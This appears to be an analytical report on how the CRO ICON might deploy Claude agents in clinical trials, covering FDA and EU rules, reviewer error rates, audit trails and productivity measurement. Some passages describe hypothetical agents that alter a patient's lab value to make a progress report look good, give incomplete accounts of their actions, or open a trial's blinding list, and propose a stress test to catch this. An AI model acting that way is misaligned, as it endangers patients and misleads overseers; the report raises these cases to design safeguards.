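The FDA excludes AI that only makes operations more efficient. Its examples are "internal workflows, resource allocation, drafting/writing a regulatory submission". The exclusion applies only if the use doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results. Most of ICON's capabilities could therefore be excluded or covered, depending on how people use them.

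| Capability | Probably excluded | Probably covered |
|---|---|---|
| Site intelligence and study planning | Ranking hospitals | Arguing to the FDA that patients at the chosen sites are representative |
| Predictive intelligence | Forecasting enrolment | Deciding which sites' data need less checking |
| Protocol optimisation | Drafting the text | Predicting that patients will be safe without an exclusion rule |
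| Ecosystem integration | Looking up how fast a hospital signs contracts | Using Claude's answer as evidence in a submission |
| Meridian | Writing letters about visits | Deciding which patient records a monitor can skip |
| CodeGen | Code for an internal progress chart | Code for datasets that the FDA will receive |
| Safety-report agent | Formatting a finished report | Finding or assessing side effects |

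The safety-report agent is the easiest to misclassify as operational. If it decides which events belong in the report, it is doing more than drafting, and the FDA lists identifying and evaluating side effects after approval among the uses its guidance covers.

ICON could argue that CodeGen is outside the guidance too, because Claude writes the program that produces the data, and it doesn't matter who wrote the program once people have verified it. The argument is reasonable but depends on the verification, since an undetected error in the code would make the results unreliable. The FDA encourages sponsors who are unsure to ask early, and the kidney trial's sponsor should do so before ICON writes the code.

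Sponsors can't avoid the guidance by leaving the AI out of the submission either. *10 Practical Takeaways From FDA's Biopharma AI Guidance* (Franklin, Dworkin and Cowlishaw, 2025) points out that the guidance also applies to records that sponsors keep and show to inspectors on request.

### The seven steps for dataset code

Applied to CodeGen in the kidney trial, the FDA's process might look like this:

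1. Define the question. Does the laboratory dataset match the hospitals' records, with the right baseline for every patient?
2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model does and what other evidence people will use. CodeGen drafts a program from the approved specification, and a programmer corrects it. A second programmer writes another version without seeing the first, and statisticians use the data only when both versions agree.
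3. Assess the risk of a wrong decision.
4. Plan how to test the model, with stricter standards for higher risks.
5. Carry out the plan, preferably after discussing it with the FDA.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan. The sponsor asks the FDA whether to submit this report or keep it for inspectors.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough. If it isn't, the sponsor can rely more on other evidence, test more rigorously, add controls, change the model or give up the use.

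In the third step, the FDA rates risk by combining the model's influence on the decision with the consequence of a wrong decision. In one of its examples, AI alone decides which patients can go home after taking a drug that may cause a life-threatening reaction. Both influence and consequence are high, so the risk is high. In another, AI checks how full a manufacturer's vials are, but staff also measure a sample from each batch. A wrong volume would have serious consequences, but the AI has little influence, so the risk is medium.

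The kidney dataset resembles the vials as long as the second programmer works independently. If ICON drops the second version to save money, the risk becomes high. Human review can't lower the consequence in this scheme, because the FDA wants sponsors to judge the consequence without regard to how they use the model.

Testing is the hardest step. ICON could have its programmers use CodeGen to rebuild 300 datasets from finished trials, then compare the results with the verified originals. The FDA wants test data that developers did not use to build the model. Anthropic may have trained Claude on public example datasets, so data from unpublished trials would make a better test. The FDA also wants sponsors to measure how well people and AI perform together, which means counting the errors that remain after the programmers correct the output.

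Even if the team makes no serious error in any of the 300 datasets, that result would be a poor reason to drop the second programmer. The true error rate could still be as high as 1%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. At that rate, a trial with 30 datasets would have a 26% chance of at least one serious error.

The FDA also asks which data developers used to pre-train a model. ICON can't fully answer for Claude, because Anthropic doesn't publish the full contents of its training data. The FDA asks for more detail when the risk is higher, so the answer would probably matter less in a trial that also used a second, independently written program.

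### Good clinical practice and the sponsor's responsibility

A use that the FDA's draft excludes must still meet good clinical practice, for which the current international guideline is E6(R3) from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Its section on computerised systems covers validation, security, training, system failures and user accounts, according to a presentation by Bregnhoj published by the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Validation means showing through documented tests that a system does what its users need.

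ACRP's *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked* (2026) explains that under E6(R3), companies should match their checks to how critical the data are. This supports light checks on visit emails and strict ones on kidney results. Sponsors must also keep thorough records of their decisions and reasons, and make sure a CRO's staff have suitable training.

Under EU law, a sponsor that hires ICON remains ultimately responsible for the trial, especially for patients' safety, even if it delegates all the work (EMA). *GAMP® and ICH GCP E6 Standards Keep Clinical Trials Current* (Carey, 2026) says that E6(R3) also requires risk-based oversight of service providers.

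A sponsor has to oversee ICON's use of Claude, and it hasn't done so if it first learns about the AI from an inspector. Oversight is hard for a biotechnology company with forty employees, which probably can't test CodeGen itself. Its contract should therefore require ICON to list the tasks that use Claude, provide its test results, announce model changes in advance and let the sponsor's auditors see the records.

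### Electronic records, the EU AI Act and data protection

The US rules on electronic records, known as Part 11, cover the records that FDA regulations require. Companies must validate their systems and keep time-stamped audit trails that show who created, changed or deleted a record. An electronic signature must belong to one person, so an agent should never approve a dataset with an employee's login. The FDA Group (2026) reports in *RA/QA News Roll* that the US government plans to update Part 11. The target dates on the government's agenda aren't binding, so ICON has to build for the current rules.

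The European Medicines Agency's (EMA's) main recent statement on AI is *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026), a set of ten principles it wrote with the FDA. Stephenson Harwood's *FDA and EMA jointly issue guiding principles of good AI practice* lists a clear context of use and a risk-based approach among them. A company that follows the FDA's seven steps would already be doing much of what the principles recommend. They are too general to settle whether a particular test of CodeGen is sufficient.

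The EU AI Act probably affects ICON less than one might expect. In *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026), the law firm Simmons & Simmons takes the view that most AI uses in developing and selling medicines fall outside the Act's strict rules for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment that month had also postponed those rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

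A tool could still fall under the high-risk rules if ICON changed its purpose. Meridian, for example, already takes account of each monitor's workload. If ICON also used it to evaluate monitors' performance, it would probably count as high-risk, because the Act puts AI that evaluates employees in that category.

The Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. If ICON offered patients in the kidney trial a chatbot, it would have to make clear that they were talking to AI. Some published AI-written text also needs a label, but EMWA notes that text under human review or editorial control is exempt. An internal visit letter is unlikely to need a label.

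Data-protection law matters more in daily work. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, health data need special protection, and the law usually still covers a record after a number replaces the patient's name. In a typical trial, the sponsor decides why and how to use the data, and ICON processes them on its behalf. ICON would therefore need the sponsor's authorisation before passing patient data to Anthropic or a cloud company, even if it keeps each client's data separate.

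Transfers of personal data to the United States are also uncertain. Sweden's privacy authority warned in July 2026 that a US Supreme Court decision might affect them, though it advised no change for now. Many companies rely on the EU's decision that the US protects personal data adequately, and the EU could revoke it. ICON could prepare by having Claude process European patients' records in Europe.

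### Can ICON's experts catch every error?

ICON promises that experts will review every output, but this promise doesn't show how many errors they find. ICON also advertises that safety reports now take minutes instead of hours, without saying whether that time includes the review. If a specialist needs 40 minutes to read a patient's file, a report drafted and reviewed in ten minutes has not been checked properly. If the ten minutes cover only the drafting, the process saves less time than advertised.

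The patient-screening studies gave mixed results for expert review. The San Antonio coordinator missed most of the eligible patients on a shortlist, while doctors in Chicago made fewer clearly unsuitable recommendations with AI help. Neither study directly measured how often people catch an AI's mistakes, and ICON has not published this figure for its reviewers.

A side effect missing from a safety report is especially hard to notice from the draft alone, so the specialist should start from the patient records. A simple program can help by comparing the number of serious events in the database with the number in the report.

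Better AI can also make reviewers less careful. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 5% of reports and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so 1% of reports go out with a serious error. A new model halves the agent's error rate to 2.5%, but the reviewers come to trust it and catch only half of the errors, so the share rises to 1.25%. ICON therefore has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch as well as how many its agents make.

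ICON can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by planting known ones. Suppose it puts 50 errors, such as wrong baselines and missing side effects, into copies of old documents and mixes these with other drafts for review. If the reviewers find 40, their detection rate is about 80%, though with only 50 planted errors the true rate could be anywhere from 67% to 89%. If the same reviewers have found 24 real errors in current work, there were probably about 30, with about six still to be found.

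This estimate works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Obvious spelling mistakes would make the reviewers seem better at catching errors than they are. ICON should base the planted errors on ones its agents have made, and keep them out of live safety reports, where a forgotten one could harm someone.

Random sampling suits low-risk work such as filing. If ICON checks 200 of 10,000 filed documents and finds no mistakes, as many as 150 of the 10,000 (1.5%) could still be misfiled. That error rate may be acceptable for meeting notes but not for safety letters, so employees should check every safety letter and sample the rest.

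The best protection for datasets is to have two people do the same task without seeing each other's version. A reviewer who reads CodeGen's program may accept its choice of baseline because the code looks sensible, but a programmer who starts from the specification has to choose a baseline independently. Comparing the two datasets will then show any disagreement.

CodeGen can still save time when each program is written twice. For example, if a programmer takes ten hours to write a program, but four to draft it with CodeGen and correct it, two human versions take 20 hours and one of each takes 14, a saving of 30%. Having Claude write both would take eight hours, but the versions would be more likely to contain the same mistake. None of these arrangements protects against a vague specification.

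### When Anthropic updates or withdraws a model

The FDA's draft recommends monitoring a model's performance over time and repeating some or all of the tests after a change, depending on how much the change matters. Its detailed advice covers drug manufacturing, where a model may run for years. Planned guidance on software assurance for AI in manufacturing and clinical research may be more specific. The FDA's drug centre added new topics to its 2026 guidance list in July, according to RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*, but The FDA Group counted 85 planned guidances on that list, so the software assurance guidance may well be late.

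In the meantime, ICON should keep using the same model version for each important task and switch only after comparing it with the new one. A better average score isn't enough reason to switch, because the new version's mistakes may be harder to notice. Suppose the old version fails six of 300 coding tests, all because of date formats that cause an error message. The new version fails only four, but in three of them its code calculates the wrong baseline without any warning. ICON should then keep the old version for datasets until it has solved the baseline problem.

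Language models can also give different answers to the same request, so each test needs several runs. ICON needs to repeat these runs after it changes its instructions to Claude, the documents that an agent searches or the tools it can use, because any of these changes can affect the output as much as switching to a new model.

CodeGen's finished programs are ordinary SAS or R code, so they will still run after Anthropic retires the model version that wrote them. Meridian, however, needs a working model for every visit. Before Anthropic retires a version, ICON should have a tested replacement or enough trained staff to prepare the visits without a model. It should also avoid switching models in the weeks before it locks the kidney trial's database, when there is little time to investigate unexpected differences.

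### Keeping a record and limiting what agents can do

If someone finds a wrong baseline two years into the kidney trial, ICON has to know which other datasets have the same problem. For each important output, the audit trail should therefore record:

- who made the request, and when
- the model version and ICON's instructions to it
- the documents and data that the agent used
- the original output and every later change
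- the tests that people ran and the name of the person who approved the result

ICON could use these records to find every program that the same version wrote from the same template. Otherwise, it might have to recheck all the datasets. The software should log the agent's actions automatically, because Claude's own account of what it did may be incomplete or wrong. These logs can contain patient data, so they need the same privacy protection as the trial's other records.

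A log records an agent's actions only after they happen. Suppose ICON tells an agent to resolve 50 data questions before the database lock. One patient has a creatinine level of 1,500 µmol/L, which looks like a typing error for 150. The agent could resolve the question by changing the number, and its progress report would look good. But the patient might have kidney failure, and only the hospital can confirm the value.

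As with clients' secrets, telling the agent not to edit a result is too weak a safeguard on its own. ICON should give the agent an account that can read the result and draft a question to the hospital but can't edit the result. Agents that file documents need permission to make changes, but ICON can limit them to certain folders, keep earlier versions and let staff stop them at any time. No agent should be able to edit its own log.

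The agents that work with hospitals should have no access to the list of which treatment each patient receives. E6(R3) has a separate section on protecting blinding, which means keeping patients and staff from knowing who receives the drug. An agent trying to explain a patient's falling kidney function might open the list and mention the placebo in a letter to the hospital. ICON couldn't correct this the way it can correct a wrong number, because the doctor would already know which treatment the patient received.

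ICON can test these limits before a trial starts. It could give an agent a copy of the database filled with invented patients, set an impossible deadline, and include what looks like a way to edit results or open the treatment list. If the agent tries to do either, ICON should find out why, even if the software blocked the attempt.

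## Measuring whether the deployment works

ICON's agents could pass every safety test without making its trials faster. On the July call, Balfe told Ryskin, the Bank of America analyst, that ICON creates value for customers by producing better insights faster, improving the speed and quality of decisions, cutting costs and making trials more predictable. Most of these aims are measurable. Minutes later, according to AllMind AI, he told another analyst that ICON judges success by how few systems it uses and how few clicks a customer needs to get an insight. Those are weaker measures, because a trial can run late even when both numbers are low.

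### What ICON has reported

In October, Balfe gave investors three figures, as Edgeman reported:

- Agents that program SDTM datasets had cut programming time by 28% on "in-scope" studies.
- Start-up throughput, the amount of start-up work that ICON completes in a given period, had risen by about 30% since the start of the year.
- SmartDraft had helped to cut the time needed to agree contracts with sites by 10% over the year. ICON wants a further 20% soon.

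The Anthropic agreement can't explain much of this. The programming agents had been running since February. The throughput figure covers January to September, and nearly seven of those nine months had passed by 28 July, when SmartDraft was still about to get its Claude back end.

The contracting figure is also lower than the 30% that Balfe gave in July. A 10% cut followed by another 20% makes a total cut of 28% or 30%, depending on whether ICON measures the second cut from the new level or the original one. The July figure may therefore have been a goal rather than a result, since Balfe's sentence on the call could mean either.

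The three results are good reasons to run a proper test, but Edgeman's account doesn't give the number of studies, the starting times or a comparison group for any of them, so they can't replace that test.

### Measures that would count

Sponsors and patients care about results that ICON's October figures don't cover. The table lists five, with a way to count each and a way it could go wrong.

| Measure | How to count it | What could distort it |
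|---|---|---|
| Time from final protocol to first patient | Working days until the first patient's first visit | ICON could rush one hospital and open the rest late, so it should also record when half are open |
| Enrolment against plan | Actual enrolment time divided by the time in the sponsor's original plan | A more generous plan improves the result without faster enrolment |
| Avoidable amendments | Number in the first two years, judged by reviewers who don't know whether the team used AI | The sponsor could postpone a change or call it unavoidable |
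| Non-enrolling sites | Share of all opened sites with no patients after 12 months | ICON could leave out sites that it closed early |
| Errors found later | Serious errors per 100 approved datasets or reports | Fewer checks find fewer errors |

Most of these results will take years. At the phase III average of 208 working days, a protocol that ICON finished with Claude in August 2026 would reach its first patient around June 2027. If the kidney trial followed this schedule, its 18 months of enrolment would end around December 2028. ICON can report on contracts and programming much sooner, but those results are weak evidence about enrolment.

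### Why higher throughput may not mean faster trials

Suppose ICON has 600 hospitals in start-up at any time and each takes six months, so 100 open every month. Sponsors then bring more trials, ICON assigns more staff, and the number in start-up rises to 780. If each hospital still takes six months, 130 open every month. Throughput has risen by 30%, but start-up is no faster.

In this relationship, which operations researchers call Little's law, throughput equals work in progress divided by the time each item takes. ICON could also reach 130 a month with the original 600 hospitals, but only by cutting start-up time to 4.6 months. So the throughput figure alone doesn't show whether ICON is starting up each hospital faster or working on more of them at once.

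ICON had more work. Its direct-fee book-to-bill ratio divides the value of new contracts by revenue, excluding costs that ICON passes on to clients. Edgeman reported that the ratio was 1.3 over the latest 12 months, about 30% higher than in the 12 months before. Extra work on that scale could produce a 30% rise in throughput without any help from AI. The two percentages may match by coincidence, since contract values don't translate directly into hospitals opened, and new contracts take time to reach start-up. Balfe credited the agents only with aiding the increase.

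ICON's burn rate, the share of its backlog of contracted work that it turns into revenue each quarter, is also a poor measure of speed. Second-quarter revenue was 8.8% of the closing backlog of $23.4 billion. By the end of the third quarter, the backlog had grown to $24.5 billion, according to ICON (2026), and quarterly revenue had fallen to about 8.3% of it. ICON had won many new contracts that had barely begun to produce revenue, and it had sold its Symphony Health business, so the lower burn rate does not show that its work slowed.

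A faster task shortens a trial only if other work was waiting for it. If other work has to wait for dataset programming for 20 of the 62 working days before an average phase III database lock, cutting programming time by 28% saves 5.6 days, or 0.4% of the whole trial. If programmers write the code while patients are still in treatment, the cut saves labour but doesn't shorten the trial.

The smaller gain in contracting could be worth more to patients. If a hospital's contract takes 100 days and is the last step before the trial can open there, a 10% cut lets the trial open ten days sooner. But if ethics approval starts at the same time and takes 120 days, the faster contract makes no difference. ICON should record what each hospital was waiting for just before the trial opened there, because that would show which tasks are worth speeding up.

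### What studies of other workplaces have found

ICON's figures are plausible for single tasks. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites a trial with more than 6,000 users of Microsoft's Copilot at 60 organisations, who finished documents 12% faster. It also cites three randomised trials with 4,867 software engineers, in which those with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot completed 26% more pull requests (proposed code changes).

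The engineers completed 26% more work in the same hours, which means they spent 21% less time on each item. ICON claims a larger gain, a 28% cut in time, which would allow 39% more output. That is believable because the engineers used an assistant from 2024 or earlier, and today's agents can do far more of the job.

Neither result shows what happened to the work afterwards. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered a doubling of output. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. Approvals without comment roughly doubled. The company kept up by letting some changes skip human review, including through automatic approval.

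Quality does not seem to have fallen. Developers reversed more changes than before, but reversals grew more slowly than the total number of changes. This is less reassuring for ICON than for a software company, because faulty software often fails in front of its users, whereas a wrong baseline in the kidney trial would produce a believable number. If CodeGen doubled the number of draft programs and ICON kept the same number of second programmers, ICON would have to either let drafts wait longer for review or check them less thoroughly. It should therefore time the whole process, including the wait for review and any later corrections.

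The benefit also depends on how often people use the tool and how well. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* cites another study, in which more than 7,000 knowledge workers had an AI assistant and the average participant used it in only 41% of weeks. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with a language model or with traditional materials. How much people improved depended on their skill at questioning the model and checking its answers, and neither their grades nor their prior knowledge predicted it.

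That was a learning exercise, so it can't show how much ICON's programmers would gain. But it suggests that if ICON tested Claude on volunteers, it would overestimate the benefit for everyone else, because volunteers probably have more of this skill than their colleagues.

### Designing a fair test

ICON runs clinical trials, and it could use the same methods to test its own software. Before giving a team Claude, it would write down the main measure, the events that mark the start and end of any timed period, which studies to include, and how to analyze the results. Each tool needs one main measure because, with ten independent measures, a useless tool would have a 40% chance of passing the usual 5% significance test on at least one.

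*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that randomised trials of AI often lack realism because researchers run them in artificial settings. ICON can avoid this by testing Claude on live work.

Contracts are the easiest use to test first. Within each country, ICON could randomly assign the kidney trial's hospitals, so that 60 in total use SmartDraft with Claude and the other 60 use the existing version. Both groups would have the same sponsor, protocol and calendar, so a change in ICON's mix of trials couldn't explain the result. Staff in both groups would also have Microsoft's Copilot, so the difference would show what Claude adds to it. Hospitals that share a legal department should go into the same group, because settling a clause with one would speed up the contract with another.

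Random assignment by hospital would work badly for CodeGen or Meridian, since colleagues share templates and advice. ICON could instead stagger the rollout across teams. With 24 programming teams, it could pick six at random to start immediately and another six every two months. All the teams would have Claude after six months, and until then ICON could compare those that had it with those still waiting. The waiting teams should keep the agents that have run since February, so that ICON doesn't attribute those agents' work to Claude.

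The waiting teams are needed for comparison because other things change at the same time. Suppose the first teams cut their average programming time from 50 days to 38. In a before-and-after comparison, Claude would appear to have saved 12 days. But if the waiting teams went from 50 days to 45 over the same months, perhaps because of Copilot or simpler studies, Claude probably saved only about seven days.

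Protocol optimisation is harder to test, because sponsors make the decisions and every trial is different. ICON could have Claude review every draft protocol but withhold its comments on wording, scheduling and recruitment from sponsors in a randomly chosen half of the trials. Reviewers could later count the avoidable amendments in each half and check how many of the withheld comments had predicted one. Comments about patient safety should go to the sponsor at once in every trial.

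ICON also has to measure quality with equal care in both groups. If auditors check AI-written datasets more closely than the others, they will find more errors in the AI-written ones even when the true error rates are the same. The auditors should therefore not know who or what wrote each file.

### How many studies a test needs

A test with too few studies can easily miss a real improvement. For a comparison of average times in two equal groups, the number of studies in each group is roughly:

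*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*s*/*d*)²

Here *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much studies normally vary, and *d* is the difference that ICON wants to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The table assumes that the standard deviation is half the average time, or 25 days for a task that averages 50.

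| True cut in average time | Studies needed per group |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1,568 |
| 10% | 392 |
| 20% | 98 |
| 28% | 50 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many studies. ICON could confirm a 28% cut in programming time with 100 studies in total, but confirming a 10% cut in the time from protocol to first patient would take 784, and few companies could run that test quickly. A sample of 784 contracts is manageable, because each hospital has its own contract and seven trials the size of the kidney trial would supply enough.

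A sponsor can conclude very little from the speed of a single trial. If times follow a normal distribution with this much variation, then even without AI, nearly three in ten studies would be at least 28% faster than average.

Low use of the tool also increases the number of studies ICON needs. If Claude cuts programming time by 28% but teams use it on only 41% of studies, the average cut across all studies is 11.5%. ICON would then need nearly 300 studies per group instead of 50. Excluding the studies where nobody used Claude would be a poor solution, because programmers may avoid using it on the hardest studies.

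Testing by team also requires more studies, because studies from the same team tend to resemble one another. If each team handles ten studies and the correlation between studies within a team is 0.05, a simple comparison of teams needs 45% more studies, which raises 50 to about 73 and 392 to about 568. A staggered rollout needs its own calculation, which also has to account for this similarity.

ICON can recover much of this loss by accounting for differences between studies that it knows about in advance, such as the number of datasets and how closely a study follows standard formats. If these explain half of the variation in programming time, the test needs half as many studies.

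Serious errors are harder to study than speed because they are rare. Suppose 1% of approved datasets contain one, and the new process doubles that to 2%. Detecting the increase would take about 2,300 datasets per group, or 77 trials with 30 datasets each. The 50 studies that can confirm a 28% gain in speed would supply only 1,500 datasets, so ICON could show that CodeGen is faster without detecting that it had doubled the rate of serious errors.

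ICON could count errors in the drafts before anyone corrects them, when errors are more common. About 200 datasets per group would be enough to detect a rise from 10% to 20% in the share of drafts with an error. To find these errors, ICON could keep the independent second program throughout the test and investigate every difference between the two programs' results.

### How accurate figures can give the wrong impression

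ICON's 28% applies to "in-scope" studies, and it could depend heavily on which studies those were. Suppose 40 of 100 studies use standard formats and take 30 days each to program, while the other 60 take 60 days each. The average is 48 days. If ICON used agents only on the 40 standard studies and compared them with the old average for all 100, it would report a 37.5% cut even if the agents had saved no time. ICON may well have made a fairer comparison, but it should publish how it decided which studies were in scope.

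A real 28% cut could also have only a modest effect on the company. In the same example, the 40 standard studies account for a quarter of all programming time, so a 28% cut on those studies alone would reduce the total by 7%.

Early results tend to look too good because the fastest work finishes first. Suppose ICON sends out 100 contracts on the same day and reports on them 60 days later. Thirty hospitals have signed, after an average of 40 days, and 70 are still negotiating. That average is far too low for the whole group, because the 70 unsigned contracts have already taken 60 days. ICON should report that 30% of hospitals signed within 60 days, and compare that with the share of earlier contracts signed in the same time.

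The changing mix of trials could also hide a small gain from Claude. Balfe said in July that phase III trials made up about half of the opportunities ICON was bidding on, up from roughly 40% a year earlier. If the trials it wins shift in the same way, and the rest are phase II, the Tufts averages imply that the time from the first patient's first visit to the last patient's last visit will increase by about 2%.

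The same shift could inflate throughput. If a phase II trial has 40 sites and a phase III trial has 120, increasing the share of phase III trials from 40% to 50% raises the average from 72 sites per trial to 80. ICON would open 11% more sites for the same number of trials. Reporting each phase separately would prevent both problems.

Someone outside ICON should check the results, since the company profits from a reputation for speed. An investigation into ICON's accounting gives sponsors and investors another reason to want this, although it did not concern the AI tools. A sponsor could ask for the dated history of every contract and dataset in its own trial. A research group such as Tufts could collect the same records from several CROs, with the clients' names removed, and publish the analysis whether or not the tools had worked.
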